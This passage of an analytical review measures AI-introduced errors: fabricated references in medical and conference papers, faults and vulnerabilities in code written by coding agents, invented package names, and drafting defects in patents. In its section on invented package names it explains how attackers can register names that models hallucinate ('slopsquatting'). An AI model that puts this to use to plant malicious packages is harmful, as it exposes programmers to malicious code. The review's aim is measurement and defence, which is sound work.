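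The 4,046 fabricated references were in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. As in the audit by Zhao and colleagues, most affected papers had few, and 2,564 (91%) had one or two. However, a paper on urological surgery had 18 among the 30 references the group could check. Two authors shared 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on topics as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. The group considers this consistent with a paper mill.

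The rate was 57% higher for review articles than for other papers, at 16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000. These are probably rates of affected papers, not of invented references, because the audit's overall average of 11.4 affected papers per 10,000 lies between them. Reviews have longer reference lists, so their higher rate doesn't show that their authors are more careless.

Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the group's main technical problem. With 97 million references to check, wrongly flagging even one in 10,000 would produce about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabrications the group reports. The software therefore applied several filters in sequence, including a language model, and people checked a sample of the results. The final precision, meaning the share of flagged references that were fabricated, was 91%, which suggests that about 3,700 of the 4,046 flagged references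 are fabricated.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) quotes two critics of the analysis. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, noted that the group had validated its method on 500 records but had published too few details about it. Mohammad Hosseini, a research ethicist at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it treats a reference that supports a paper's conclusions the same as one mentioned in passing. Flemyng's point matters more for explaining the conflict with Zhao and colleagues' count, because without those details nobody can work out how many fabrications the filters removed.

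### Two counts of one archive

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two audits aspect by aspect but doesn't discuss why the numbers for PubMed Central differ so much.

| | Zhao and colleagues | *Lancet* audit |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 374,807 (a random tenth), 2020 to 2025 | 2,471,758, January 2023 to February 2026 |
| Eligible references | Scholarly works with a title | References with a PubMed identifier |
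| First test | Search for the title | Compare the reference with the identifier's record |
| Measure | Rise in unmatched references since November 2022 | References that no database contains |
| Human check | 100 unmatched references per archive | 500 records |
| Result | 8,140 in August 2025 | 4,046 in the whole period |

The counts differ partly because 8,140 covers one month and the *Lancet* total covers three years. Spread evenly, the *Lancet* total is about 108 a month, and 8,140 is 75 times as large. But the rate rose steeply, reaching 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers by the end of 2025. The audit covers about 66,000 papers a month, so this rate corresponds to roughly 340 fabricated references a month. Comparing monthly counts for late 2025 therefore shrinks the gap by a factor of about three, but 8,140 is still 24 times as large.

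Different eligibility rules probably explain most of the gap between the counts. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the *Lancet* group checked 97.1 million of 125.6 million references and excluded the other 23% because they had no PubMed identifier. (Badalova and Mayr describe the rule as requiring either a PubMed identifier or a DOI, a permanent code for an online document.) A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so a reference to it can carry one only by accident. The rule therefore excludes the references most likely to be invented.

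One such accident led the journal *PNAS* to retract a commentary in July 2026. According to *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), the commentary's authors asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references it produced were untraceable. The *Lancet* method could have caught these fabrications if the original identifiers had stayed attached to them, but it could not have caught a reference that a chatbot invented without an identifier.

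A reader who commented on the Retraction Watch article called 4,046 "almost certainly a massive undercount" for this reason. The commenter suspects that publishers' software, or the archive's, attached many of the identifiers by matching invented references to real papers with similar details. As an example of what the rule misses, the commenter found a materials science paper with at least nine suspicious references, some by "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", whose DOIs led nowhere. That paper is not in PubMed Central, so neither audit would have covered it.

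The eligibility rule alone could explain almost all of the difference between 340 and 8,140 invented references a month. It excludes about 760,000 references a month, and if 1% of those in late 2025 were invented, that would be 7,600 a month. The 1% is a guess, although the exclusion is documented. Someone could test this explanation by counting how many of the unmatched references that Zhao and colleagues found in PubMed Central carry a PubMed identifier, since it is wrong if nearly all of them do.

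The *Lancet* audit may also have missed fabrications among the references it checked. According to Practical Neurology, the group estimated precision but not recall, the share of fabricated references that the audit caught. Strict filters usually lower recall, but nobody knows by how much here. If the 8,140 figure were correct and the eligibility rule had no effect, the filters would have had to miss about 96% of all fabricated references. That is possible, but it would be a very poor result for a system built to find them.

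Badalova and Mayr show how hard it is to catch problematic references without also flagging sound ones. They tested five free tools on 104 references, 33 of them problematic, from three documents. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 of the sound references but missed 15 of the problematic ones. Most of the problematic references came from one document, so the exact rates are not reliable. Still, no tool was close to accurate enough to audit millions of references without further filtering.

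Matching thresholds probably matter less. Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis with a looser rule for matching titles and a lower minimum number of citations in Google Scholar, and the rise appeared every time. The thresholds in the *Lancet* audit are harder to assess because it is unknown whether its software treated every Google Scholar entry as proof that a work exists. If it did, it would have missed invented references that Scholar had copied from the citing paper.

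Thresholds can also mislead when researchers use them to diagnose errors. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of survey papers about AI, treats an unmatched reference as a likely fabrication if its best similarity score is below 25%, and as a probable parsing error otherwise. Since models often produce titles that resemble real ones, this rule would classify some invented references as parsing errors.

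The excess might also contain many real works that the indexes don't yet cover. To test this, Zhao and colleagues had eight students search the internet for 100 unmatched references from each archive, all from the third quarter of 2025. In all four archives, the regression's estimate of the share that was invented fell within the 95% interval for the share the students could not find.

A sample of 100 gives a wide interval, but not wide enough to explain a 24-fold difference. If the old unmatched rate in PubMed Central was 0.07%, an excess of 0.27% would mean that about 79% of the unmatched references were invented. The interval around that result would run from about 70% to 86%. Even at 70%, there would be more than 7,000 invented references a month. The estimate would be far too high only if the students had failed to find a large number of works that exist.

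An audit of computational linguistics papers allows a direct comparison between subtracting a baseline and confirming each case. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences. They selected references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv and searched four databases for the titles. They then checked the references without a close match by hand, stopping once they had confirmed one invented reference in a paper.

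The share of papers with a candidate rose from 14.30% in 2024 to 18.06% in 2025, and the share with a confirmed invention rose from 0.28% to 2.59%. Without the manual check, the 2024 figure would have been about 50 times too high, so an unmatched reference is very weak evidence against any single paper. But the increase was 3.8 percentage points for candidates and 2.3 points for confirmed cases, so subtracting the 2024 candidate share from the 2025 share gave a result about 1.6 times as high as confirming each case did. If the methods differ by a similar factor in PubMed Central, the choice of method explains little of the gap.

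Naddaf and Quill provide a third count for 2025, which doesn't depend on PubMed identifiers. Grounded AI took a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers, drawn from a biomedical archive and from Crossref, and ranked them by how suspicious their references looked. *Nature*'s journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65, found only genuine references in 22, and could not decide about 13. The 65 are about 1.6% of the sample. If the same rate held for all seven million or so scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference.

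This rate is about seven times the *Lancet* figure of one in 458 for the same year. The *Nature* sample covers all subjects, and fields such as computer science may have higher rates than medicine. The journalists checked only 100 publications, though, and the tool had found some risk in a few hundred more. Their result is much closer to that of Zhao and colleagues, who found that the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference had risen by 2 percentage points or more in every archive.

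But those figures from Zhao and colleagues don't quite fit together. At 8,140 invented references a month, PubMed Central would receive about 12 per 100 papers. If only two papers in 100 were affected, each would have about six, which is too many for errors that are supposed to be thinly spread. The 2-point rise may be an average over a longer period, while the 8,140 is for only the last and worst month of that period.

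On this evidence, thousands of invented references probably entered PubMed Central each month in late 2025, and the *Lancet* audit counted a small and unusual subset of them. The 12-fold rise it reports would still hold for all invented references if the share that gets a PubMed identifier stayed the same from 2023 to 2025.

### Counts from conferences

Counts for computer science conferences disagree in similar ways, on a smaller scale. Sakai and colleagues call their result a lower bound because they looked only at references that mentioned certain venues and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. EMNLP, the last of their conferences, had the highest rate, 3.70%. They have no data from before ChatGPT, but the rate was only 0.28% in 2024, so the baseline rate of human error is unlikely to be large.

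Two counts of fabricated citations in NeurIPS 2025 papers differ widely. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 fabricated citations in 53 accepted papers, about 1% of the total. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, July 2026) found at least two likely fabrications in roughly one paper in 20. The round figure of 100 suggests that Ansari worked from a list rather than a complete search, so 1% is probably too low. *Phantom References* also uses a broader definition of fabrication, which includes real titles with a substantially wrong author list.

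| Audit | Conferences in 2025 | Condition for counting a paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | NeurIPS | On a list of 100 fabricated citations | about 1% |
| *GhostCite* | Eight in AI and security | At least one invalid reference, confirmed by hand | 1.61% |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL, EMNLP | At least one nonexistent work, among references to certain venues | 2.59% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS, USENIX Security | At least two nonexistent works or wrong author lists | about 5% |

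The highest figure comes from RefChecker, a tool that flagged half of the sound references in Badalova and Mayr's test. Its false-alarm rate must have been much lower in the conference audit, where Russinovich and colleagues usually found fewer than 1% of references to be fabricated. They ignored small discrepancies such as a wrong year, and the tool searched the web again for references it could not resolve. But even a small false-alarm rate would matter. At a rate of 0.5%, with 40 references per paper, about 2% of papers would have two or more false flags.

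Every count depends on how it treats references that give a real title but wrong details. Zhao and colleagues search by title, so they don't count these references. They consider the omission minor, citing Tramèr's earlier analysis, *Trends in LLM-generated citations on arXiv*, as evidence that such cases are few compared with invented titles. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment that suggests otherwise. Researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews with 176 references. Nearly 20% of the references were fabricated, and 45% of the rest contained errors, often a wrong DOI, so real references with errors outnumbered fabricated ones by almost two to one. The experiment doesn't prove Tramèr wrong about arXiv, because authors may correct more of these errors before publication or introduce some themselves.

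The latest audits also point to an increase. Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026) reports that the share of articles by scientists in the Netherlands that contain nonexistent references has risen sevenfold since ChatGPT's arrival. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which examines research on computing education, confirmed 30 of 464 candidates as invented references after a strict manual check. They appeared in 14 papers. At SIGCSE TS, a conference in that field, the number rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Those 17 came from seven papers, so a few authors could account for much of the rise. Badalova and Mayr also mention ACL 2026, whose organisers found citations to nonexistent literature in the final versions of more than 100 accepted papers. Such checks will lower future counts even if authors rely on chatbots as much as before.

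### Real sources, false claims

None of these audits counts citations of real papers for claims those papers don't make. Zhao and colleagues believe this error is more common than invention, and Hosseini told Retraction Watch that invented references are the "tip of the iceberg", but neither gives a rate.

Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from academic search products such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit. These products retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation, and they almost never invented a reference. But they sometimes cited a real paper for a claim it did not support. If authors switch from chatbots to such products, the number of invented references will fall, and an observer who looks only at that number may wrongly conclude that AI-assisted citations have become reliable.

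There is some indirect evidence that models already influence the choice of real references. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with unmatched references, the genuine references also favoured productive and highly cited authors. Presumably a model suggested many of these references, but we can't tell from a reference list whether the citing authors then read the papers.

Measuring how often papers misrepresent the sources they cite would take far more work than counting invented references. People misrepresented real papers long before chatbots, so researchers would have to measure AI's effect as an increase over the earlier rate. Suppose that 10% of citations misrepresented their source before ChatGPT and 11% do now. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers would need to check about 15,000 citations from each period, reading enough of every cited paper to judge the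 claim. At ten minutes per citation, that is 5,000 hours of work. A language model could do the reading, but if its false-alarm rate were one percentage point higher for recent papers, the results would show about the same increase even if nothing had changed.

PubMed Central adds about three million references a month, so a rise of one percentage point in the share that are misleading would add 30,000 misleading citations a month. That is nearly four times the highest estimate of invented ones.

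## What do code repositories show that documents cannot?

When a paper cites a real source for a claim that the source doesn't support, the error can go unrecorded for years. Software errors are more likely to be found because people run the program, and whoever fixes one normally does so in the repository that contains it. Researchers can therefore study AI errors that somebody has already found and corrected, including kinds that checking an index would not reveal.

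Most public projects keep this record with a program called Git and publish it on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Each commit, or saved set of changes, has a date, an author's name and a short message. To add commits to a project's main version, people usually open a pull request, a proposal that others can test and comment on. The project's maintainers then either merge the pull request, which adds its commits to the main version, or close it. If a merged change causes trouble, someone can revert it with a new commit that undoes it, or repair only the faulty part. Git can also list the last commit that changed each line of a file, so when someone repairs a line, a researcher can look up when the faulty version was added and under whose name.

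### Who wrote the code?

A name in the record is useful here only if it shows whether an agent was involved. An agent is an AI system that can edit files, run programs and open pull requests by itself. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of trace in a census of more than 180 million repositories. Some agents commit under their own account. Others add a line to the commit message, such as one naming Claude as co-author. The tool Aider appears as a suffix to the programmer's name. Many tools leave only a configuration file, which shows that a project prepared to use the tool but not which lines the tool wrote.

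A search for one kind of trace can miss most of an agent's activity. Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when they searched for its account, and 850,157 when they also searched commit messages. Pull requests give a different picture again. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, describe a collection of 932,791 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 repositories. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev recognises them by agents' accounts, labels that the agents' platforms attach, and commit data. Khosravani and Mockus compared this collection with their own census:

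| Agent | Pull requests, December 2024 to July 2025 | Signed commits, up to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex opened 87% of the pull requests but left almost no trace in the commits. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to squash merging, in which a maintainer combines all of a pull request's commits into a new one and the agent's name disappears. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found a simpler reason: Codex doesn't sign its commits in the first place, and fewer than 2% of them have any marker.

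A signature shows that an agent took part, but not that it wrote everything. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes an audit of 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent made the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, the agent and a person both contributed substantive changes in 21.8%, and a person made them in 6.2%.

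Unsigned AI code is probably a much bigger problem. *LLMVul* (2026) scanned 321,000 commits from 1,200 repositories and found a sign of AI in 2.2%. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a trained classifier instead, and estimated that the most experienced developers used AI for 28% of their code and new GitHub users for 41%. The two results are not directly comparable, because the classifier looked only at Python functions (short, self-contained blocks of code). The classifier also has the same weakness as classifiers for prose, because its training examples of AI code came from the researchers' own prompts, which had one model describe a human-written function from 2018 in English and another write code from the description. Still, the gap is so wide that most AI-written code must be unsigned.

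### Rejected and reverted changes

*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected 46.41% of the pull requests that agents opened to fix bugs. But many rejections have nothing to do with the quality of the code. For *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), researchers examined 600 rejected pull requests by hand. Reviewers had abandoned 38% of them, and another 31% had problems such as duplicating other work. Only 22% had problems in the code, and 3% were incorrect solutions.

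If the 22% also held for bug fixes, maintainers would have rejected about 10% of agents' fixes because of the code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite another study that found clear agent failure in 35.7% of rejections, which would raise that share to 17%. The true share could be higher still, because nobody established whether the abandoned pull requests worked.

Acceptance is not a reliable sign of quality either. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a count in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that drew no comments and found that their effect on security did not influence whether maintainers accepted them. However, over 98% had no net effect on the number of vulnerabilities, so maintainers had little to react to. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that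 an automatic scanner flagged new security problems in 11.1% of Cursor's accepted pull requests.

Merge rates are also a poor way to rank agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that the odds of a merge were 7.1 times as high for Claude Code as for Devin, and interprets the higher merge rates as superior performance. But developers typically supervise Claude Code while it works, whereas they delegate whole tasks to Devin. A developer who watches the agent can discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it, and that attempt never counts as a rejection.

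A revert is stronger evidence of failure because a maintainer had already accepted the change. Khosravani and Mockus found that people reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For Aider, the figures were 0.17% and 0.90%. For OpenHands, which people often use to start new projects, they were 1.38% and 1.03%. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 repositories and estimated that reverts removed agents' lines at 1.42 times the human rate. However, the 95% interval runs from 0.57 to 3.54, so the true rate for agents could be lower than the human rate or more than three times as high.

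Reverts are too rare to serve as a general measure of error. Programmers can repair a faulty change instead of undoing it, and they sometimes revert a sound change because it arrived too early or conflicts with another one.

### Later fixes

For each merged pull request, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched the next 30 days for another that AIDev labels as a fix and that changed at least one of the same files. They found a candidate fix for 22.9% of agents' pull requests. Two of the researchers judged a sample of 50 pairs, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the rest by comparing the changes. Only 4.5% of agents' pull requests had a verified fix, meaning one that repaired a problem the original pull request had introduced. Counting every candidate would have given a rate about five times as high.

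During a period with data on both groups, 3.68% of agents' pull requests and 2.34% of human ones needed a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39), which corresponds to a probability ratio of 1.59. If AI caused the whole difference, it would account for about 37% of the errors in agents' pull requests, and people would have made the other 63% anyway. In absolute terms, the excess is only 1.3 fixes per 100 merged pull requests.

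A verified fix is much better evidence of failure than a rejection, because somebody identified a specific fault. But the number of fixes also depends on how people work, so some of the excess for agents could reflect different habits. When an agent's pull request was fixed, the same agent made the fix 69.6% of the time, and people who use agents this way may open a new pull request for every small correction. A human programmer may put a correction straight into the main version, where this method would not find it.

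Xia and Miller took every line that agents and people had added to their 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026, found any later commit that changed or removed it, and classified that commit's purpose. This method counts fixes whether or not they were made through pull requests. Agents' lines were about as likely as human lines to change overall, but bug fixes changed them at 1.51 times the rate for human lines (95% interval 1.06 to 2.16). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines.

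Several other studies count changes of all kinds, which is a poor measure of failure because programmers also rewrite good code to add features. The results also depend heavily on the method. In *Will It Survive?* (2026), agents' lines changed later than human lines. Rahman and colleagues reanalysed the same 215 repositories in 88 ways. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in many analyses, and almost none showed the opposite. For Devin, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories showed earlier changes than in human code when the researchers treated every line as independent evidence. But lines are not independent, because one commit can change a thousand of them at once. When the researchers allowed for this, only three of the 22 comparisons showed earlier changes, no more than when they shuffled the labels.

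Classifying a commit's purpose is another source of error. An earlier version of their keyword search looked for preventive security work by matching "auth", as in "authentication", but this also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to commits, so agents' code appeared to receive far more preventive maintenance than it did. Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data and found that the result for corrective changes depended on which classifier they used. Xia and Miller's classifier closely matched a person's labels on 100 commits, so their finding is plausible, but Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they compared the changes themselves.

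Khosravani and Mockus appear to find the opposite. When a person fixed a bug in a file, the previous commit to that file came from Claude Code only 0.33 times as often as Claude Code's share of the project's commits would predict. But they counted only bug fixes by people, and in Xia and Miller's data, agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agents' lines. Doubling the ratio to allow for this gives 0.66, still well below one. The rest of the conflict may arise because agents and people often work in different parts of a project, and because a bug may come from a commit earlier than the previous one. Khosravani and Mockus call their method a coarse proxy.

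None of these methods counts faults that nobody has repaired. Liu and colleagues scanned AI-signed commits for defects, then ran their checkers again on the latest version of each project. According to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 22.7% of the issues were still there. Some of the others may have disappeared only because someone deleted or rewrote the code for another reason.

### Vulnerabilities traced to AI commits

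A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and people who find one in public software often publish an advisory about it. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* uses these advisories to trace vulnerabilities back to AI. Its software finds the commit that fixed the flaw, identifies the earlier commits that wrote the faulty lines, and checks them for signatures of AI tools. A language model then judges whether a commit with such a signature caused the flaw. The tracker attributes one flaw in a program called MyTube to Claude Code. It let an attacker gain an administrator's powers by registering a passkey without logging in.

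By March 24, 2026, the tracker had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI out of 46,831 advisories. Only 24% of the advisories had a known fix to trace, so the more meaningful share is 78 of about 11,200, or 0.7%. Claude Code alone accounts for more than 4% of public commits. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, attributed the low count to gaps in detection and rejected the conclusion that AI writes safer code than people do. Another likely reason is that many vulnerabilities published in 2026 are in code that people wrote before these agents existed.

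In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Hanqing Zhao estimated that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700. He cited OpenClaw, which relies heavily on AI-written code and has over 300 advisories. The researchers could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them because the project's developers had removed most of the signatures. OpenClaw may not be typical, so this estimate is little more than a guess.

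The counts for individual tools are no more useful. Claude Code was responsible for 27 of the 35 cases in March, but it always leaves a signature, according to Hanqing Zhao, while Copilot's suggestions inside a code editor leave none.

The number of cases rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March. Either more AI-written code or a more thorough search for flaws could explain the rise. The search has since intensified. Epoch AI reports that notable organisations published around 2,500 serious vulnerabilities in July, about five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Later counts of AI-linked vulnerabilities could therefore rise even if agents introduced no more flaws than before.

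Vulnerability databases contain flaws invented by AI, much as documents contain fabricated citations. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that AI had invented 54 of 55 vulnerabilities from a single repository, yet they reached the US government's official database. This should have little effect on the Georgia Tech count, which requires a commit that fixed the flaw. A more serious problem is that the count omits the vulnerabilities agents repair, which a full account of AI's effect on security would have to include. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) looks for AI signatures among the commits that fixed published flaws.

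### Invented package names

The closest counterpart in code to a fabricated citation is the name of a package that doesn't exist. A package is code published in a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, that programmers install by typing its name. If a model invents a name, an attacker can register it and wait for people to install the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation called this "slopsquatting", as *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) notes.

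*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) compares laboratory rates from two generations of models. In an earlier test with 576,000 code samples from 16 models, commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of their package references, and open-source models invented 21.7%. In the new test, five leading models of 2026 invented between 3.63% and 5.02%, about the same as the best commercial models of 2024. All five invented 104 of the same names, which are obvious targets for an attacker.

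As with references, these tests can fail to match a name even though the package exists. The first three versions of the paper compared names with package lists from 2025, which would not include newer packages. They also treated the names used inside a program as package names, although the two can differ. For example, programmers install the image package Pillow but refer to it as PIL in their code.

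Finding a package name on PyPI does not show that the package is safe. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Unlike a fabricated court case, an invented package name can become real, because anyone can publish a package under it.

All of these rates come from the laboratory, and the rate in real repositories is probably much lower. An invented package normally causes an error as soon as someone tries to install it, whereas a lawyer can file a brief that cites an invented case. An invented package name should therefore almost never survive in a repository unless someone has registered it. Xia and Miller studied a related error in real repositories, the use of real packages with known vulnerabilities. Agents introduced these at 1.10 times the human rate, measured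 per line of the files that list a project's packages. An auditor could measure invented names directly by checking those files against the registry as it stood on the date of each commit.

### Comparing agents with people

Agents and people do different mixes of work. New features make up 43.0% of agents' pull requests in AIDev and 29.4% of human ones, according to Khosravani and Mockus. Even for a single agent, the mix can depend on which records one counts. Bug fixes make up 27% of Devin's pull requests but 46% of its direct commits.

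The difference in tasks could explain some of the excess of later fixes, but probably not all of it. If new features needed fixing three times as often as other changes, whoever wrote them, agents' pull requests would need fixing $(1 + 2 \times 0.430)/(1 + 2 \times 0.294) \approx 1.17$ times as often as human ones. That is well below the observed ratio of about 1.6 but within its 95% interval. Agents may also get easier or harder tasks within each category, which the labels don't show.

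Reviewers also treat AI code and human code differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI code than for human code, even though many agents' pull requests get no human review. In Xia and Miller's data, the rate of change in agents' lines relative to human lines was about 6% higher for every additional ten percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. Projects that skip reviews may also be careless in other ways, so this doesn't prove that reviews would have helped. Still, later fixes depend on how the code was checked as well as on the agent that wrote it.

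The human group also contains AI-written code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) built the original comparison set from pull requests that the known agents had not opened in the same popular projects, so code that a person pasted from a chatbot would count as human. This makes the difference between the groups look smaller. If 28% of the supposedly human code in Xia and Miller's study came from AI and needed bug fixes as often as signed AI code, the true ratio would be about 1.9 instead of 1.51.

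Commits made with Cursor carry no signature, so *Speed at the Cost of Quality* compares whole projects before and after they adopted it instead of labelling individual changes. The comparison group was projects that adopted Cursor later or not at all. Xia and Miller summarise the result as a temporary increase in development speed and a lasting increase in code complexity and in warnings from automatic checkers. Many of the comparison projects probably used earlier AI tools, so the study estimates what Cursor added to existing practice, not the difference between AI and no AI. It also can't show whether Cursor wrote the code behind the warnings or whether developers became less careful once they could work faster.

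All of these studies use public code, and Xia and Miller warn that their findings may not apply to private software. They selected projects with regular activity from both agents and people, so their sample excludes small experiments as well as company code. Companies can require a review of every change, which might catch more errors, but they may also give agents larger tasks, and outsiders can't see the results.

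The fairest test would compare verified faults in changes that the same developer made with and without an agent, in the same project and on similar tasks. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study close to this, in which maintainers merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than human ones from the same authors and projects. But acceptance is a weak sign of quality. The best available evidence on faults is therefore Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' comparison within the same repositories and period, which found that agents' changes needed a verified fix about 1.6 times as often as human changes.

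That comparison covers only pull requests from the first half of 2025, and developers have since moved to much better models. Xia and Miller's data run to May 2026 and give a similar ratio, so the gap had not obviously closed by then. But their ratio is an average over 13 months, which could hide a recent improvement, and neither study includes the models developers use now.

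## What do patents show, and why is so little known?

Patents are the least studied of the four public records. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, and in return the inventor must explain publicly how to make and use it. Numbered sentences called claims define what the owner could forbid. The description explains the invention, using numbers to refer to parts of the drawings. In chemistry and biology, it often includes accounts of experiments, called examples. The application also cites earlier patents and papers, which help a patent examiner judge whether the invention is new.

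Cited patents are harder to check than cited papers. The United States numbers its patents consecutively and has granted more than 12 million, so a made-up number will nearly always belong to some real patent. An auditor also has to check that the patent's inventor and subject match the citation. Even a source that exists may have fabricated contents. *Are Fake Papers Prior Art?*, an article by the law firm SLW, points to 139 questionable papers on Google Scholar, probably written with a GPT model, and warns that examiners could cite them against an application.

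Software can check whether the reference numbers in the text match those in the drawings, and whether a chemical structure gives each atom a possible number of bonds. But a structure can pass even if nobody has ever made it. Invented experimental data is the hardest error to recognise, and in American patents it is often not an error.

### Experiments that nobody performed

US law allows inventors to describe experiments they never performed and to give results for them. Lawyers call these prophetic examples. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) formally recognised them in 1981, but the practice is much older, as Freilich and Ouellette explain in *Science Fiction* (2019). One patent describes a 46-year-old woman with arthritic shoulder pain who is injected with botulinum toxin. Her pain subsides within a week, and the relief lasts about two to six months. This patient probably never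 existed, and the only sign of that is the present tense. Drafters may use the past tense only for experiments that someone has performed. If they break this rule, a court can declare the whole patent unenforceable.

In *Prophetic Patents*, Freilich (2019) used the tense rule to measure how common these examples are in more than two million American patents and applications in chemistry and biology. Software split the examples sections into separate examples and classified each by its tense. In patents granted between 1976 and 2017, 17% of the examples were prophetic. Of the patents with examples, 24% had both prophetic and real ones, and 6% had only prophetic ones. A patent agent checked 100 examples by hand and found that the software had missed six prophetic examples and labelled three real ones as prophetic. If that sample is typical, the true share is about 20%.

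Invented data in a patent is therefore not by itself a sign of AI. The human baseline for invented experiments is many times higher than the rate of under 1% for invalid citations in *GhostCite*, and it changes over time. Freilich found that the prophetic share fell from 26% for patents first filed in 1981 to 9% for those from 2015, or about half a point a year, possibly because applicants have become less willing to pay attorneys to write such examples. Language models make them almost free to write, so a rise after 2022 would be good evidence of AI use, but not of AI error, because the examples would be as lawful as before.

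An invented experiment described in the past tense would be a real error. A model could easily produce one, since scientific papers normally report experiments in the past tense. But a reader would need the laboratory's records to tell it from a genuine result.

Prophetic examples also vary in how well they predict. One patent gave results for a year-long trial of an osteoporosis drug in 35 people before the trial had taken place. The drug was later approved, and millions of doses were sold. Another patent described a man with pancreatic cancer who took a plant extract for three years and whose tumour shrank, although real experiments had found the extract extremely toxic.

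Scientists who cite these patents rarely mention that the experiments are hypothetical. Freilich took 100 patents that contained only prophetic examples and that an article or book had cited for a specific point. In 99 cases, the citing author did not make clear that the information was prophetic. One wrote that a chemical reaction "has been carried out". The 95% interval for this rate runs from about 95% to nearly 100%, but it applies only to patents without any real examples. People can make these errors without AI, and an audit that checks only whether sources exist would pass all 99 citations.

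Freilich and Ouellette propose that drafters label these examples as hypothetical. The patent attorneys they interviewed agreed that a labelled example would give equally strong legal protection. Labels would also make the baseline easier to measure.

### Human patents and machine drafts

Contradictions within a document are easier to count than invented experiments. *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications* (Chai, Wang and Wang, 2025) compared 80 human-written patents with 80 AI-generated ones. The human patents came from eight technical fields and were published between 2015 and October 2022, before ChatGPT. For each one, the researchers gave a drafting tool, either Eureka or MindFlowing, the patent's abstract, claims, technical description and drawings, and had it generate a new description. Experts then annotated the defects in the anonymised texts. The researchers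 work at Patsnap, which makes Eureka.

| | Human | Eureka | MindFlowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Average length in words | 5,330 | 4,577 | 2,756 |
| Defects per document | 7.1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| Defects per 1,000 words | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| High-risk technical defects per document | 0.33 | 1.90 | 1.83 |
| Low-risk technical defects per document | 1.91 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Drawings that do not match the text | 4% | 31% | 89% |

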